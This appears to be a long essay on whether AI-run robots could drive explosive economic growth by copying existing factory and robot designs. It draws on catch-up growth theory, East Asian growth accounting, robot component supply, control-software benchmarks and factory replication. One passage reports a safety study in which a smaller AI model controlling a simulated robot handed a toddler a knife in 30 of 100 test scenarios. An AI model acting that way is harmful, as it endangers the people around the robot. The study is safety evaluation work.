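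Machines can also arrive without spreading far. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that the delay before a new technology reaches poor countries has shrunk greatly, to about six years for the internet, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely people use a technology once it arrives has grown. A country with a few modern factories can obtain the designs, but its average output depends on how many such factories it builds and runs.

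To catch up, a country also needs what Abramovitz called social capability, meaning technical skill, experience in managing large companies, banks and markets that can raise large sums, and openness to new firms. He wrote that the countries with the most potential for fast growth are "technologically backward but socially advanced". Western Europe and Japan fitted that description after the Second World War, when their methods were far behind America's but they had educated workers and long experience of industry. They also had spare farm labour, reopened trade and governments that supported investment, so they could use their potential quickly.

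The weakness of this idea is that it can explain any outcome after the fact, because whether a country caught up becomes the evidence for whether it had social capability. Abramovitz admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it" and suggested years of schooling as a rough stand-in for the technical part. Social capability can also grow, because countries change their schools and companies as they gain experience with new technology. A follower whose social capability grows fast enough could overtake the leader.

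Early British manufacturers could pay for much of their expansion out of their own profits, but latecomers needed larger sums sooner because they started with bigger plants and costlier machines. In *Backwardness and the Role of Banking*, Good (1973) describes Gerschenkron's view that German banks filled this gap by directing both money and management to industry. In Russia, capital and capable entrepreneurs were so scarce that only the state could start rapid growth, by force if necessary. Fishlow notes that this included holding down consumption so that the country could save more. On this theory, banks should matter most in moderately backward countries and less in both the richest and the poorest.

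None of this helps if powerful people would rather not industrialise. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models rulers who may block new technology because the changes it brings could help rivals replace them. Rulers who face strong competition rarely block it, since they would also lose power by falling behind, and nor do rulers so secure that change cannot threaten them. Blocking is most likely when rulers are safe for now but could lose their position if the economy changed. This gives a different view of the Russian state from Gerschenkron's. Acemoglu and Robinson present Russia's landed aristocracy as an elite that blocked industry for much of the nineteenth century. Their model also implies that a foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, which fits the Russian government's turn towards railways and industry after it lost the Crimean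 War.

Gerschenkron built his theory mainly from countries that industrialised. Fishlow considers this one of its main limitations, because failures to industrialise have since come to seem at least as important as successes. The theory describes the substitutes some countries found for missing banks or skills, but does little to explain why so many others found none.

### When there is less left to copy

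The successful latecomers did more than reproduce foreign plants. Amsden and Hikino (1993) describe the late industrialisers of the twentieth century as "learners", which borrowed technology that experienced firms already sold and then improved it. They contrast these countries with Britain, the United States and Germany, which had led by inventing new products and processes or by being first to commercialise them on a large scale. Copying and inventing are therefore less distinct than they appear in the growth formula. A company that adapts a foreign steel process to local ore does some engineering of its own, even if it invents nothing new to the world.

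Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti modelled the shift from imitation to innovation in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006). In their model, a company becomes more productive partly by imitating the world's best methods and partly by building on local knowledge. If imitation adds 2% of the frontier's productivity each year, a country with a fifth of that productivity gains 10%, while a country near the frontier gains only about 2%, so more of its growth has to come from its own innovations.

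Copying and inventing need different institutions. Copying takes heavy investment, which large established companies with experienced managers and secure finance can make. Japan and South Korea grew quickly with business groups of this kind, which their governments often supported. Inventing depends more on finding the most talented managers and letting weak companies fail. A country should therefore switch at some point from protecting its established companies to exposing them to competition. Subsidies and limits on competition can speed up growth early on, but they also enrich companies that can then lobby to keep these policies. If the lobbying succeeds, the country can stop catching up before it reaches the technological frontier.

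Economists call this kind of stall a middle-income trap, but the evidence that it is common is weak. Patel and colleagues found that middle-income countries have grown faster than both richer and poorer ones since the mid-1980s.

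## Whether self-copying factories grow like a catching-up country

When a poor country industrialises, its factories usually adopt better methods from abroad while its workers get more machines. The formula for catch-up growth describes the gain from better methods. Robots that built more robots and factories of existing designs would add machines instead. How far the comparison holds depends on how much of past catch-up growth came from better methods and how much from more machines.

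Economists separate the two with growth accounting:

output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth) + productivity growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to the owners of equipment and buildings. Suppose workers receive 60% of income and owners 40%, the capital stock grows by 10% and the workforce grows by 2%. The extra capital then adds 4 percentage points to output growth and the extra labour adds 1.2. If output grows by 7%, the remaining 1.8 points are productivity growth. That remainder includes the effect of better methods from abroad, but also every other change in efficiency and any error in the data.

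### More machines or better methods in East Asia

Sarel (1995) calculated in *Growth in East Asia* that the average South Korean in 1990 was more than seven times as rich as their parents had been in 1960. Outside Asia, the average person was 72% richer. Many economists assumed that productivity in East Asia had also grown exceptionally fast.

Young (1994) checked this for four economies in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, using censuses and unpublished tables. The contributions below, in percentage points a year, are his growth rates multiplied by the income shares. They cover 1966 to 1990 (1991 for Hong Kong) and leave out farming in South Korea and Taiwan.

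| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Added capital and labour, with better schooling counted as part of labour, account for about two-thirds of growth in Hong Kong and all of it in Singapore. Productivity grew no faster than it had in many rich and Latin American countries over similarly long periods.

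Krugman's *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) made Young's results famous by comparing Singapore with the Soviet Union. Soviet planners had moved millions of people from farms to cities and put a growing share of industrial output into new factories. Output rose quickly, but efficiency hardly improved. Krugman argued that Singapore had also grown through "perspiration rather than inspiration", and that its growth would have to slow because it could not repeat its increases in employment and investment. The share of its people in work had risen from 27% to 51% and could not double again. Investment had risen from 11% of output to more than 40%, and he thought a further rise to 70% would be ridiculous.

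He considered Japan a real case of technological catch-up. Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau's estimates, reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, support the distinction. By their estimates, technical progress accounted for 46% of Japan's growth between 1957 and 1990, compared with 14% of South Korea's. So although Japan's growth matched the catch-up formula well for several decades, it is a poor precedent for growth by adding machines alone, and Singapore is a better one.

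Hsieh (2002) made the main challenge to Young's figures in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, which estimated productivity from wages and returns on capital instead of quantities. Hsieh found that the return on capital in Singapore had stayed constant. If the country had simply added machines, each new one should have earned less than the last. His estimates of annual productivity growth exceed Young's by more than 2 percentage points for Singapore and by 1 point for Taiwan, but are similar for South Korea and Hong Kong.

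In *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, Fernald and Neiman (2010) traced the disagreement over Singapore largely to favoured companies, which received cheap loans and tax breaks and earned monopoly profits. Market interest rates therefore did not reflect what these companies paid for capital. After adjusting for this, they found that Singapore's technology had slightly worsened, much as Young had concluded. Even on Hsieh's figures, added capital and labour would account for most of the growth in all four economies.

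However, growth accounting cannot show how fast these economies would have grown without foreign technology. A better production method makes it worthwhile to buy more equipment, and the output from that equipment is counted as a contribution from capital. New machines can also have better designs than the old ones. South Korea might have invested much less if its companies could only have bought more of the machines they already had.

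### What changes when factories can make workers

An economy that copies its own best factories has no technological gap to close, so the gap term in the catch-up formula would be zero. Its growth would get no boost from being behind, and it would not slow as a catching-up country's growth does when the gap narrows.

One small exception is that even in a rich country, the average plant is less productive than the best plant in the same industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a gain from closing this gap, but an economy can make that gain only once.

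Singapore's growth faced a different limit, diminishing returns. Krugman gives the example of an imaginary country where each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 of goods a year. Equipment earns a 40% return, and the country invests a fifth of its output. In the first year, each worker gets another $2,000 of equipment, which raises output by $800, or 8%. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, the return might be only 25% to 30%, which would slow growth to 5% or 6%.

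Suppose the same country could also build, for $15,000, a machine that does everything a worker does. Each worker earns the $6,000 of output that does not go to the owners of equipment, so the machine would also bring its owner $6,000 a year, the same 40% return as other equipment. A machine worker and its equipment would together cost $25,000. Investing $2,000 per existing worker would add enough of these pairs in the first year to equal 8% of the existing workforce, so output would again grow by 8%.

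After that, the two economies diverge. The table uses a standard production function in which capital earns 40% of income, and it ignores wear.

| Years | Output with human workers only | Growth rate | Output with manufactured workers | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.0% | 1.0 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.6% | 2.2 | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.4% | 5.0 | 8.0% |
| 30 | 2.8 | 1.7% | 11.0 | 8.0% |
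| 50 | 3.7 | 1.1% | 55 | 8.0% |

In this comparison, neither the economy with human workers nor the one with manufactured workers invents anything. With manufactured workers, equipment per worker stays constant, so returns do not fall. If 5% of machines wore out each year, output with human workers would never exceed about 2.5 times its starting level, while output with manufactured workers could keep growing at 3% a year.

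The 8% rate comes from investing a fifth of output. If the economy with manufactured workers reinvested all of its output, it would grow by 40% a year and double in 1.7 years. Binder argues that economies today consume about four-fifths of what they produce because there would be nobody to staff more factories.

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing workforce, wages return to their old level once the country has built enough equipment for everyone, and the economy is simply larger. Immigration resembles copying more closely than catch-up growth does, but human populations grow slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu put the highest long-run rate at around 3% a year, which a robot workforce could far exceed.

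Robots might also avoid the differences in output per worker found between cotton mills that used much the same machines. Every factory can run the same AI software, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that companies could select the best-performing system and copy it. Differences in power supply, transport and government would remain.

### What stays fixed when labour does not

Even if an economy can manufacture workers, its land, ore, sunlight and atmosphere are limited. As these become scarce relative to machines, diminishing returns set in again.

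How quickly diminishing returns come back depends partly on how much the fixed resource contributes to production. In Krugman's example, labour earns 60% of income, so with a fixed workforce, ten times as much equipment would cut growth from 8% to 2%. If the fixed resource were instead land that earned 5% of income, the same increase would cut growth only to about 7%.

That comparison assumes that extra machinery can always make up for scarce land. If it cannot, land's share of income rises until, as Trammell and Korinek note, land earns almost all income. The small share that natural resources earn today is weak evidence that their share would stay small, because an industrial explosion would change the scale of production within a few years.

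Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold, or six doublings, before filling it. That would leave no room for farms or forests, so the practical limit is lower. There is enough sunlight for energy use to grow even more, but we can't infer from this whether existing machines could capture that much energy or what materials they would need.

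Binder expects coal and gas to last much longer than oil, but says that climate damage would ultimately limit how much of them an economy could burn. Builders could respond by copying existing designs for solar panels and nuclear plants.

A fixed resource therefore forces an economy to invent only when neither more machinery nor a known substitute works at the required scale. Whether the objection to growth by copying holds depends on the particular resources and designs, so general growth theory cannot settle it.

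Britain's Industrial Revolution is a precedent for an economy becoming less dependent on a fixed resource. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, draws on a 2025 study of British growth by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Population, wages and capital all rose quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. But rents stayed almost flat, so production must have come to depend less on land. The essay attributes this to steam power and coal, which replaced energy from wood and farmland, and suggests that AI could similarly free production from dependence on labour. However, the steam engine was an invention, so the precedent also supports the critics, who expect an economy that outgrows its resources to need new technology.

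### Floor, ceiling or poor comparison

An industrial explosion could be at least as fast as past catch-up growth. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, and at times reached 15%, with a human workforce it could not quickly expand. An economy that could manufacture workers would not have that limit. In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that 30% growth, their threshold for explosive growth, is only twice China's fastest rate, and that AI could help plan the expansion.

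There is also a case for treating catch-up growth as a ceiling. The fastest-growing countries adopted better methods while they added machines. They could buy equipment from richer countries, and many could move workers off farms. Fernald and Neiman describe another advantage, identified by the economist Jaume Ventura. A small country can delay diminishing returns by exporting capital-intensive goods, because its exports replace production elsewhere. The world as a whole has nobody to export to. An industrial explosion would lose all these advantages if it spread worldwide with fixed technology.

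Neither argument gives a good strict limit. The floor holds only if full automation arrives and no resource runs short. The ceiling leaves out the largest difference, which is that past economies could not build their own workforce. Catch-up growth is therefore a poor guide to how fast copying could go or when it would stop. The speed depends on how much equipment each unit of output needs and how much output the economy reinvests, and resources determine when growth stops. East Asia does show that an economy can grow very quickly for decades mainly by adding capital and labour.

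Erdil and Besiroglu did not think the resource question was settled. They estimated that growth had accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and that one new bottleneck, slow human population growth, had appeared in that time. From this, a simple statistical rule gave a 40% chance that another would appear before growth became ten times faster. One past bottleneck is very little evidence, and after looking at land, energy and capital, they concluded that the chance of a resource or investment limit blocking explosive growth was substantially lower than 40%.

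They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also warned that the forecast uses growth models outside the conditions in which they have been tested. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, Erdil still argued in 2025 that automating any substantial fraction of tasks would greatly raise growth.

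## Whether a general-purpose robot exists that is ready to copy

An economy can manufacture robot workers only if someone has designed a working robot. Binder's growth rates depend on a general-purpose robot, meaning a machine that can do many manual jobs under software control, whether or not it looks like a person.

As of late 2026, nobody sells a robot that could take over all the manual jobs in factories, in mines and on building sites. But factories already mass-produce most of the parts for one, and robot-control software has improved very quickly since September. The main disagreement is whether better software would be enough or robots also need much better hands.

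### What a finished design would have to do

The robot would have to do most manual tasks, including threading cables, clearing jammed machines and cleaning up spills, as well as production-line work.

The robot would also have to last long enough to pay for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would do so in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours of continuous work, if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. At a quarter of human speed, it would need 4,000 hours, or five and a half months. It could still be worth building, because by running day and night it would do as much work each week as one full-time employee.

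Robots would also need to repair each other and run the factories that make them. That includes tending the machine tools that cut gears, the production lines that wind motors, and the chip plants, which are among the hardest factories to copy.

### Production and prices

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates world robot production for the research group Epoch AI. Humanoids were the rarest type in 2025, but their output was growing fastest.

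| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid output would reach about 75 million a year by 2031 if it kept doubling every six months, but this trend started from almost nothing. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security. Robotic arms do far more industrial work than either, mainly in car and electronics factories, and their output is growing slowly.

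Robot bodies are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus, according to Binder. In 2025 Forethought estimated that a humanoid costs between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At the top of that range, which is five times the price Binder assumes, growth would be slower but still fast.

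The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that robot prices will fall the way computer prices did. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he says that machines that lift real loads might at best become four times cheaper. This is a good argument against forecasts that depend on robots getting ever cheaper, but growth by copying does not require that.

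### Motors, gears and batteries

An actuator is the assembly that moves a joint, usually a motor with gears and sensors. Industrial arms have used actuators for decades, so engineers know how to make precise and durable ones. It is still unclear how quickly factories could make enough of them for humanoids.

Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number that a fairly basic humanoid needs. The table shows how many humanoids a year current output could supply if none of it went to other buyers.

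| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Servo motors, which move to a set position | 4.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors or high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |

Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries are left out because the world makes so many of them. Battery factories, for example, produce about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of capacity a year. A million humanoids carrying 2 kilowatt-hours each would need a thousandth of that. A battery that runs down in a few hours would be a nuisance on a remote building site, but factory robots could swap batteries or plug into the mains.

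The tightest limit comes from reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. The basic humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of each type is enough for 500,000 robots a year, around 30 times the output of 2025.

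Better hands would lower this limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Their basic design has about 22, including 12 strain wave gears, the compact type that suits wrists and fingers. If a robot needed 44 more strain wave gears for its hands, today's output would supply only about 210,000 robots a year. Finger gears are also smaller than most that existing suppliers make.

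However, this is a shortage of gear factories, which copying can fix. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres that chips need, and gear makers can work without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect current expansion plans to double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times if demand for robots suddenly surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Motors also need magnets, some of which contain scarce metals, and building more factories would not fix that scarcity.

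They also modelled a surge in demand at the end of 2027, caused by robots becoming able to do most manual work. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They consider annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Production above 15 million would require unusually good luck, particularly with reducers.

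This scenario assumes that people still manage and staff the factories, so it describes the start of an industrial explosion better than its later speed. Suppose production reached 10 million robots a year and each robot did the work of four people. Replacing a billion workers would require 250 million robots, which would take 25 years to build at constant output but less than five if output doubled every year.

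### Hands and touch

Industrial grippers with two fingers are a mature product, but hands with several independently moving fingers are much less reliable. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results from July 2026 for both. A pair of robotic arms with simple grippers succeeded in about 74% of general tests of picking up and putting down objects. A humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36% of attempts to screw one in, 40% of attempts to close a ziplock bag and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag.

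The light bulb results matter for repair because a robot replacing a worn part has to take a machine apart and put it back together. Assembly is harder than disassembly because the threads have to line up before a part can be screwed in.

Google DeepMind's next version was better at several awkward tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it that November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of software that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that, compared with an earlier model, its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

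In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks makes the best-known case that such progress will stall. He argues that human skill depends on touch, and says that a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Many companies train humanoids on videos of people working, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip. He thinks more video would not fill that gap, and that companies would have to build hands that can feel, then collect data on touch. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

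Brooks is right that touch sensing is immature. Torque sensors in the joints measure the force on a limb, but they are a poor substitute for feeling a screw catch its thread. Yet robots have learned more without fingertip touch than one would expect from his argument. The company Physical Intelligence tried its robots on household tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had devised as a test for humanoids. They succeeded 52% of the time on average, and most tasks used under nine hours of training data. Software without the company's pre-training on robot data failed every task.

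In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says the results cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Homes are harder for robots than most factories, because every kitchen is different and children may get in the way.

### Control software in late 2026

Most robots still repeat programmed movements or follow a remote operator (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). General-purpose robots need software that can handle a new task without months of engineering.

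The strongest recent result on a production line comes from two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by Apptronik and running Google DeepMind's software, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

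A 96% success rate is good for a trial but low for a factory. If the figure applied to each bracket, a robot would complete a ten-bracket kit without a mistake only about two times in three. At one bracket a minute, it would make a mistake about every 25 minutes. A robot that noticed and corrected its own mistakes would lose only a little time, but one that needed help would require a person nearby. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line, so it is hard to tell which case applies.

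General-purpose language models can now also control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

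OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, a task close to real assembly work that it had learned from only five practice runs. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The models could already walk, aim and plan, but they handled awkward or floppy objects very badly.

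Real robots succeed less often on hard tasks. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, most of it spent on failed attempts that take about three minutes and cost about $12 each. That is about $230 an hour, nearly eight times the cost of the $30-an-hour worker in Binder's example.

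The same company tracks how often the best control software outscores π0, a leading model from 2024. For two years the odds doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasted another year, the top model would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace.

The faster trend is recent, and it depends heavily on two models that raised the odds from about 20 to 1 to about 100 to 1 within eight days. Robot forecasts also have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects examples going back to 1983, when a Wall Street analyst told *Time* that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. But those forecasters had no machine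 that could learn an assembly task from five practice runs.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that Claude models that behaved well in written scenarios often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so 30% is not a normal error rate. But a robot that misunderstands a building site could do expensive damage.

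None of these tests measures how long a robot lasts. Simulated robots never wear out, and a short trial may end before anything breaks. The PhAIL leaderboard comes closer by recording how many items a real robotic arm moves per hour and how long it runs before it fails or needs help. *PhAIL ranks top robotics foundation models on real hardware* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that in the first results, four control models picked orders more slowly and less reliably than people. Those results predate the rapid gains of autumn 2026, but an arm with a simple gripper is also sturdier than a humanoid with 20 moving finger joints. There is therefore only weak evidence that a humanoid could work for thousands of hours with only routine repairs.

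### Whether only control was missing

Binder argues that hardware is not the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement, which was expensive. Remote manipulators got around this by using a human operator's judgement. People have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude hands, a capable AI should also be able to.

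These examples show that a skilled mind can compensate for a poor hand, but they are weaker evidence about speed and cost. According to Binder, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. If remote-controlled hands had been nearly as fast and cheap as human ones, companies in rich countries could have saved money by hiring operators in poorer countries to run factory robots. Connection delays may partly explain why they didn't, but slow or expensive hardware is probably also a reason.

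Slow hardware would matter less for autonomous robots than for robots that people operate remotely, since an autonomous robot needs no wage and can work all night. But some jobs have to be done quickly, because concrete sets, hot metal cools, and a slow robot on a moving line holds up all the others.

Letting a person operate the robot is a good way to separate control problems from hardware problems. If the person succeeds where the software fails, better control would be enough, but if the person also struggles, the robot needs better hands or sensing. PhAIL compares its models with people who work by hand and people who operate the same robot remotely. Researchers would need to run the same comparison for wiring, fine assembly and repair to settle the dispute between Binder and Brooks.

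Some recent failures clearly came from control. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot easily with the same hands. In the same tests, language models beat dedicated robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at opening doors and pouring.

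Binder's case is therefore strong for lifting, carrying, sorting, loading machines and simple assembly. It is much less certain for work with cables, fabric and small fasteners, because nobody has shown that today's robot hands could do it fast enough, even under excellent control.

### Doing without human-like hands

Specialised machines could take over much of the work that is hard for humanoids. Binder expects an automated workforce of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and arms on moving bases. Engineers can bolt a drill to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip the drill and pull its trigger. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, partly because a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. Brooks expects there to be many robots called humanoids within fifteen years, but he thinks they won't look like people or today's models.

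Control software may also move between these machines fairly easily. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's July model could adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. Robot arms spread slowly partly because engineers programmed each one for each job, and software like this could remove much of that work.

Specialised machines are harder to use in copied factories, however, because today's factories are designed around human workers. A robot with human-like abilities could work in an exact copy of an existing plant. For specialised machines, engineers would first have to redesign many workstations and some products, for example by replacing a loose cable with a snap-in connector. They could do this with known parts and methods, and could copy the redesigned plant once it worked. But a simple copying calculation leaves out the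 engineering time needed for the first plant of each kind.

People could do the remaining manual work for a while, if they could learn it. If nine-tenths of industry's manual work were automated, production could grow about tenfold before it ran short of people. At one doubling a year, that would give engineers a little over three years to build robot hands that could do the rest.

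## What it takes to build a second copy of a working factory

A company with a working factory already has the drawings, the software and a list of suppliers, so it can build a second one without inventing anything. But the second factory may take from one year to more than ten to open, and it may work badly at first. Even a two-year wait is long in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy quadruples in that time.

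### Knowledge that is not in the drawings

Workers know things about a factory that they never write down and may not even notice. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from written descriptions alone, and the ones that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some builders did not know that the length of certain wires mattered.

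Owning the design is not always enough to make the product again. In the 2000s the US government needed more of a secret material codenamed Fogbank, which it had made for nuclear warheads until 1989. It had kept few records and most of the experts had left, and the new material had faults. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The original workers had included the impurity unintentionally, and a modern cleaning step removed it.

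AI could make tacit knowledge much easier to pass on, because every factory could run the same software. But an AI can learn only from what it observes or finds in records. Without data on the impurity, it would have faced the same puzzle as the engineers at Los Alamos.

A second factory also needs a supply of parts. Tesla opened its Shanghai car plant quickly, but only about 30% of the parts came from China at first, according to the plant's manufacturing director. A single new plant can rely on existing suppliers, but doubling a whole economy would require doubling the supply of parts too.

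### How Intel copies a chip plant

Once the machines are in place, engineers have to start them up, adjust them and find the faults. This stage, called commissioning, is especially difficult in chip plants. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the US, making a chip takes thousands of steps, and a change in step 50 might cause defects in step 350.

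The share of chips that work is called the yield, and small errors can greatly reduce it. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps. If each step spoils one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips will work, but if each step spoils one in 1,000, only 37% will.

Intel used to let each new plant make its own changes to a process, and new plants often had lower yields than the original. It then developed a method called "Copy Exactly!", which Chris McDonald described in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998). Engineers copy everything that might affect the process, unless that is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage. They match chemical purity, machine settings and software, and even the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They then compare measurements from both plants, from individual process steps to finished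 chips.

The method works because engineers who copy enough of a process can move it without fully understanding it or knowing which details matter. But a plant cannot adopt a local improvement unless Intel is ready to make the same change everywhere.

This makes it harder to redesign a factory for robots while copying it. Chip plants need less redesign than most factories. Leading-edge ones are already fully automated apart from maintenance and repair, according to the Samsung engineer.

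The engineer estimates that leading-edge companies have needed one to two years of test production to reach good yields. AI could analyse defects faster, but a single batch of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, can take months to go through the plant. However, most of that learning is for new processes. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened its first advanced plant in Arizona, it used a process it already ran in Taiwan and reported comparable yields as soon as volume production began. For TSMC, the slow part was building the plant and installing the machines. In 2023 it postponed production because it could not find enough skilled installers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

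### Fast and slow copies

The table compares construction times for several plants, measured from the start of construction to first deliveries for the car plant, volume production for the chip plants, and commercial operation for the nuclear reactors.

| Plant | Construction began | In production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | January 2019 | December 2019 | 1.0 |
| TSMC Fab 18, first phase, Taiwan | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | 2.3 |
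| TSMC, first Arizona plant | April 2021 | Late 2024 | 3.6 |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | September 2021 | Late 2025 | 4 |
| Shin-Kori 1 reactor, South Korea | June 2006 | February 2011 | 4.7 |
| Vogtle 4 reactor, United States | November 2013 | April 2024 | 10.4 |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's plant, built in 168 days, as an example of the best current practice. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build most industrial structures in three to six months. That is plausible for a car plant, since Tesla came close with human workers. It is much less certain for chip plants or reactors, where even the fastest took several times as long. Some steps also have a minimum duration. The Samsung engineer notes that concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and that some equipment has to run for weeks or months before its faults appear.

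Nuclear power is a useful test of copying because several countries have built the same reactor many times. South Korea has built a series of very similar reactors since the 1990s. Hanul 3, one of the first, took five years and one month to build. Shin-Kori 1, started 13 years later, took four years and eight months. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs also fell in South Korea, but rose in France and rose steeply in the United States.

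France also built long series of standard reactors, and many of the early ones took about six years. But it kept moving to larger designs, which took longer. Its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, first supplied the grid in December 2024, 17 years after construction began. When South Korea moved to a larger design, the first reactor also took longer, at more than eight years, partly because builders had to replace cables that had forged safety certificates.

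Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel's *Nuclear Reactors' Construction Costs* (2015), which analysed reactors in France and the United States, provides the best evidence that copying itself helps. It found that experience with a reactor model made later copies cheaper, but only if the same firm managed the design and construction. Building fewer designs at once shortened construction, and new designs raised costs. This fits the idea that much of the useful knowledge is held by the builder rather than written in the plans.

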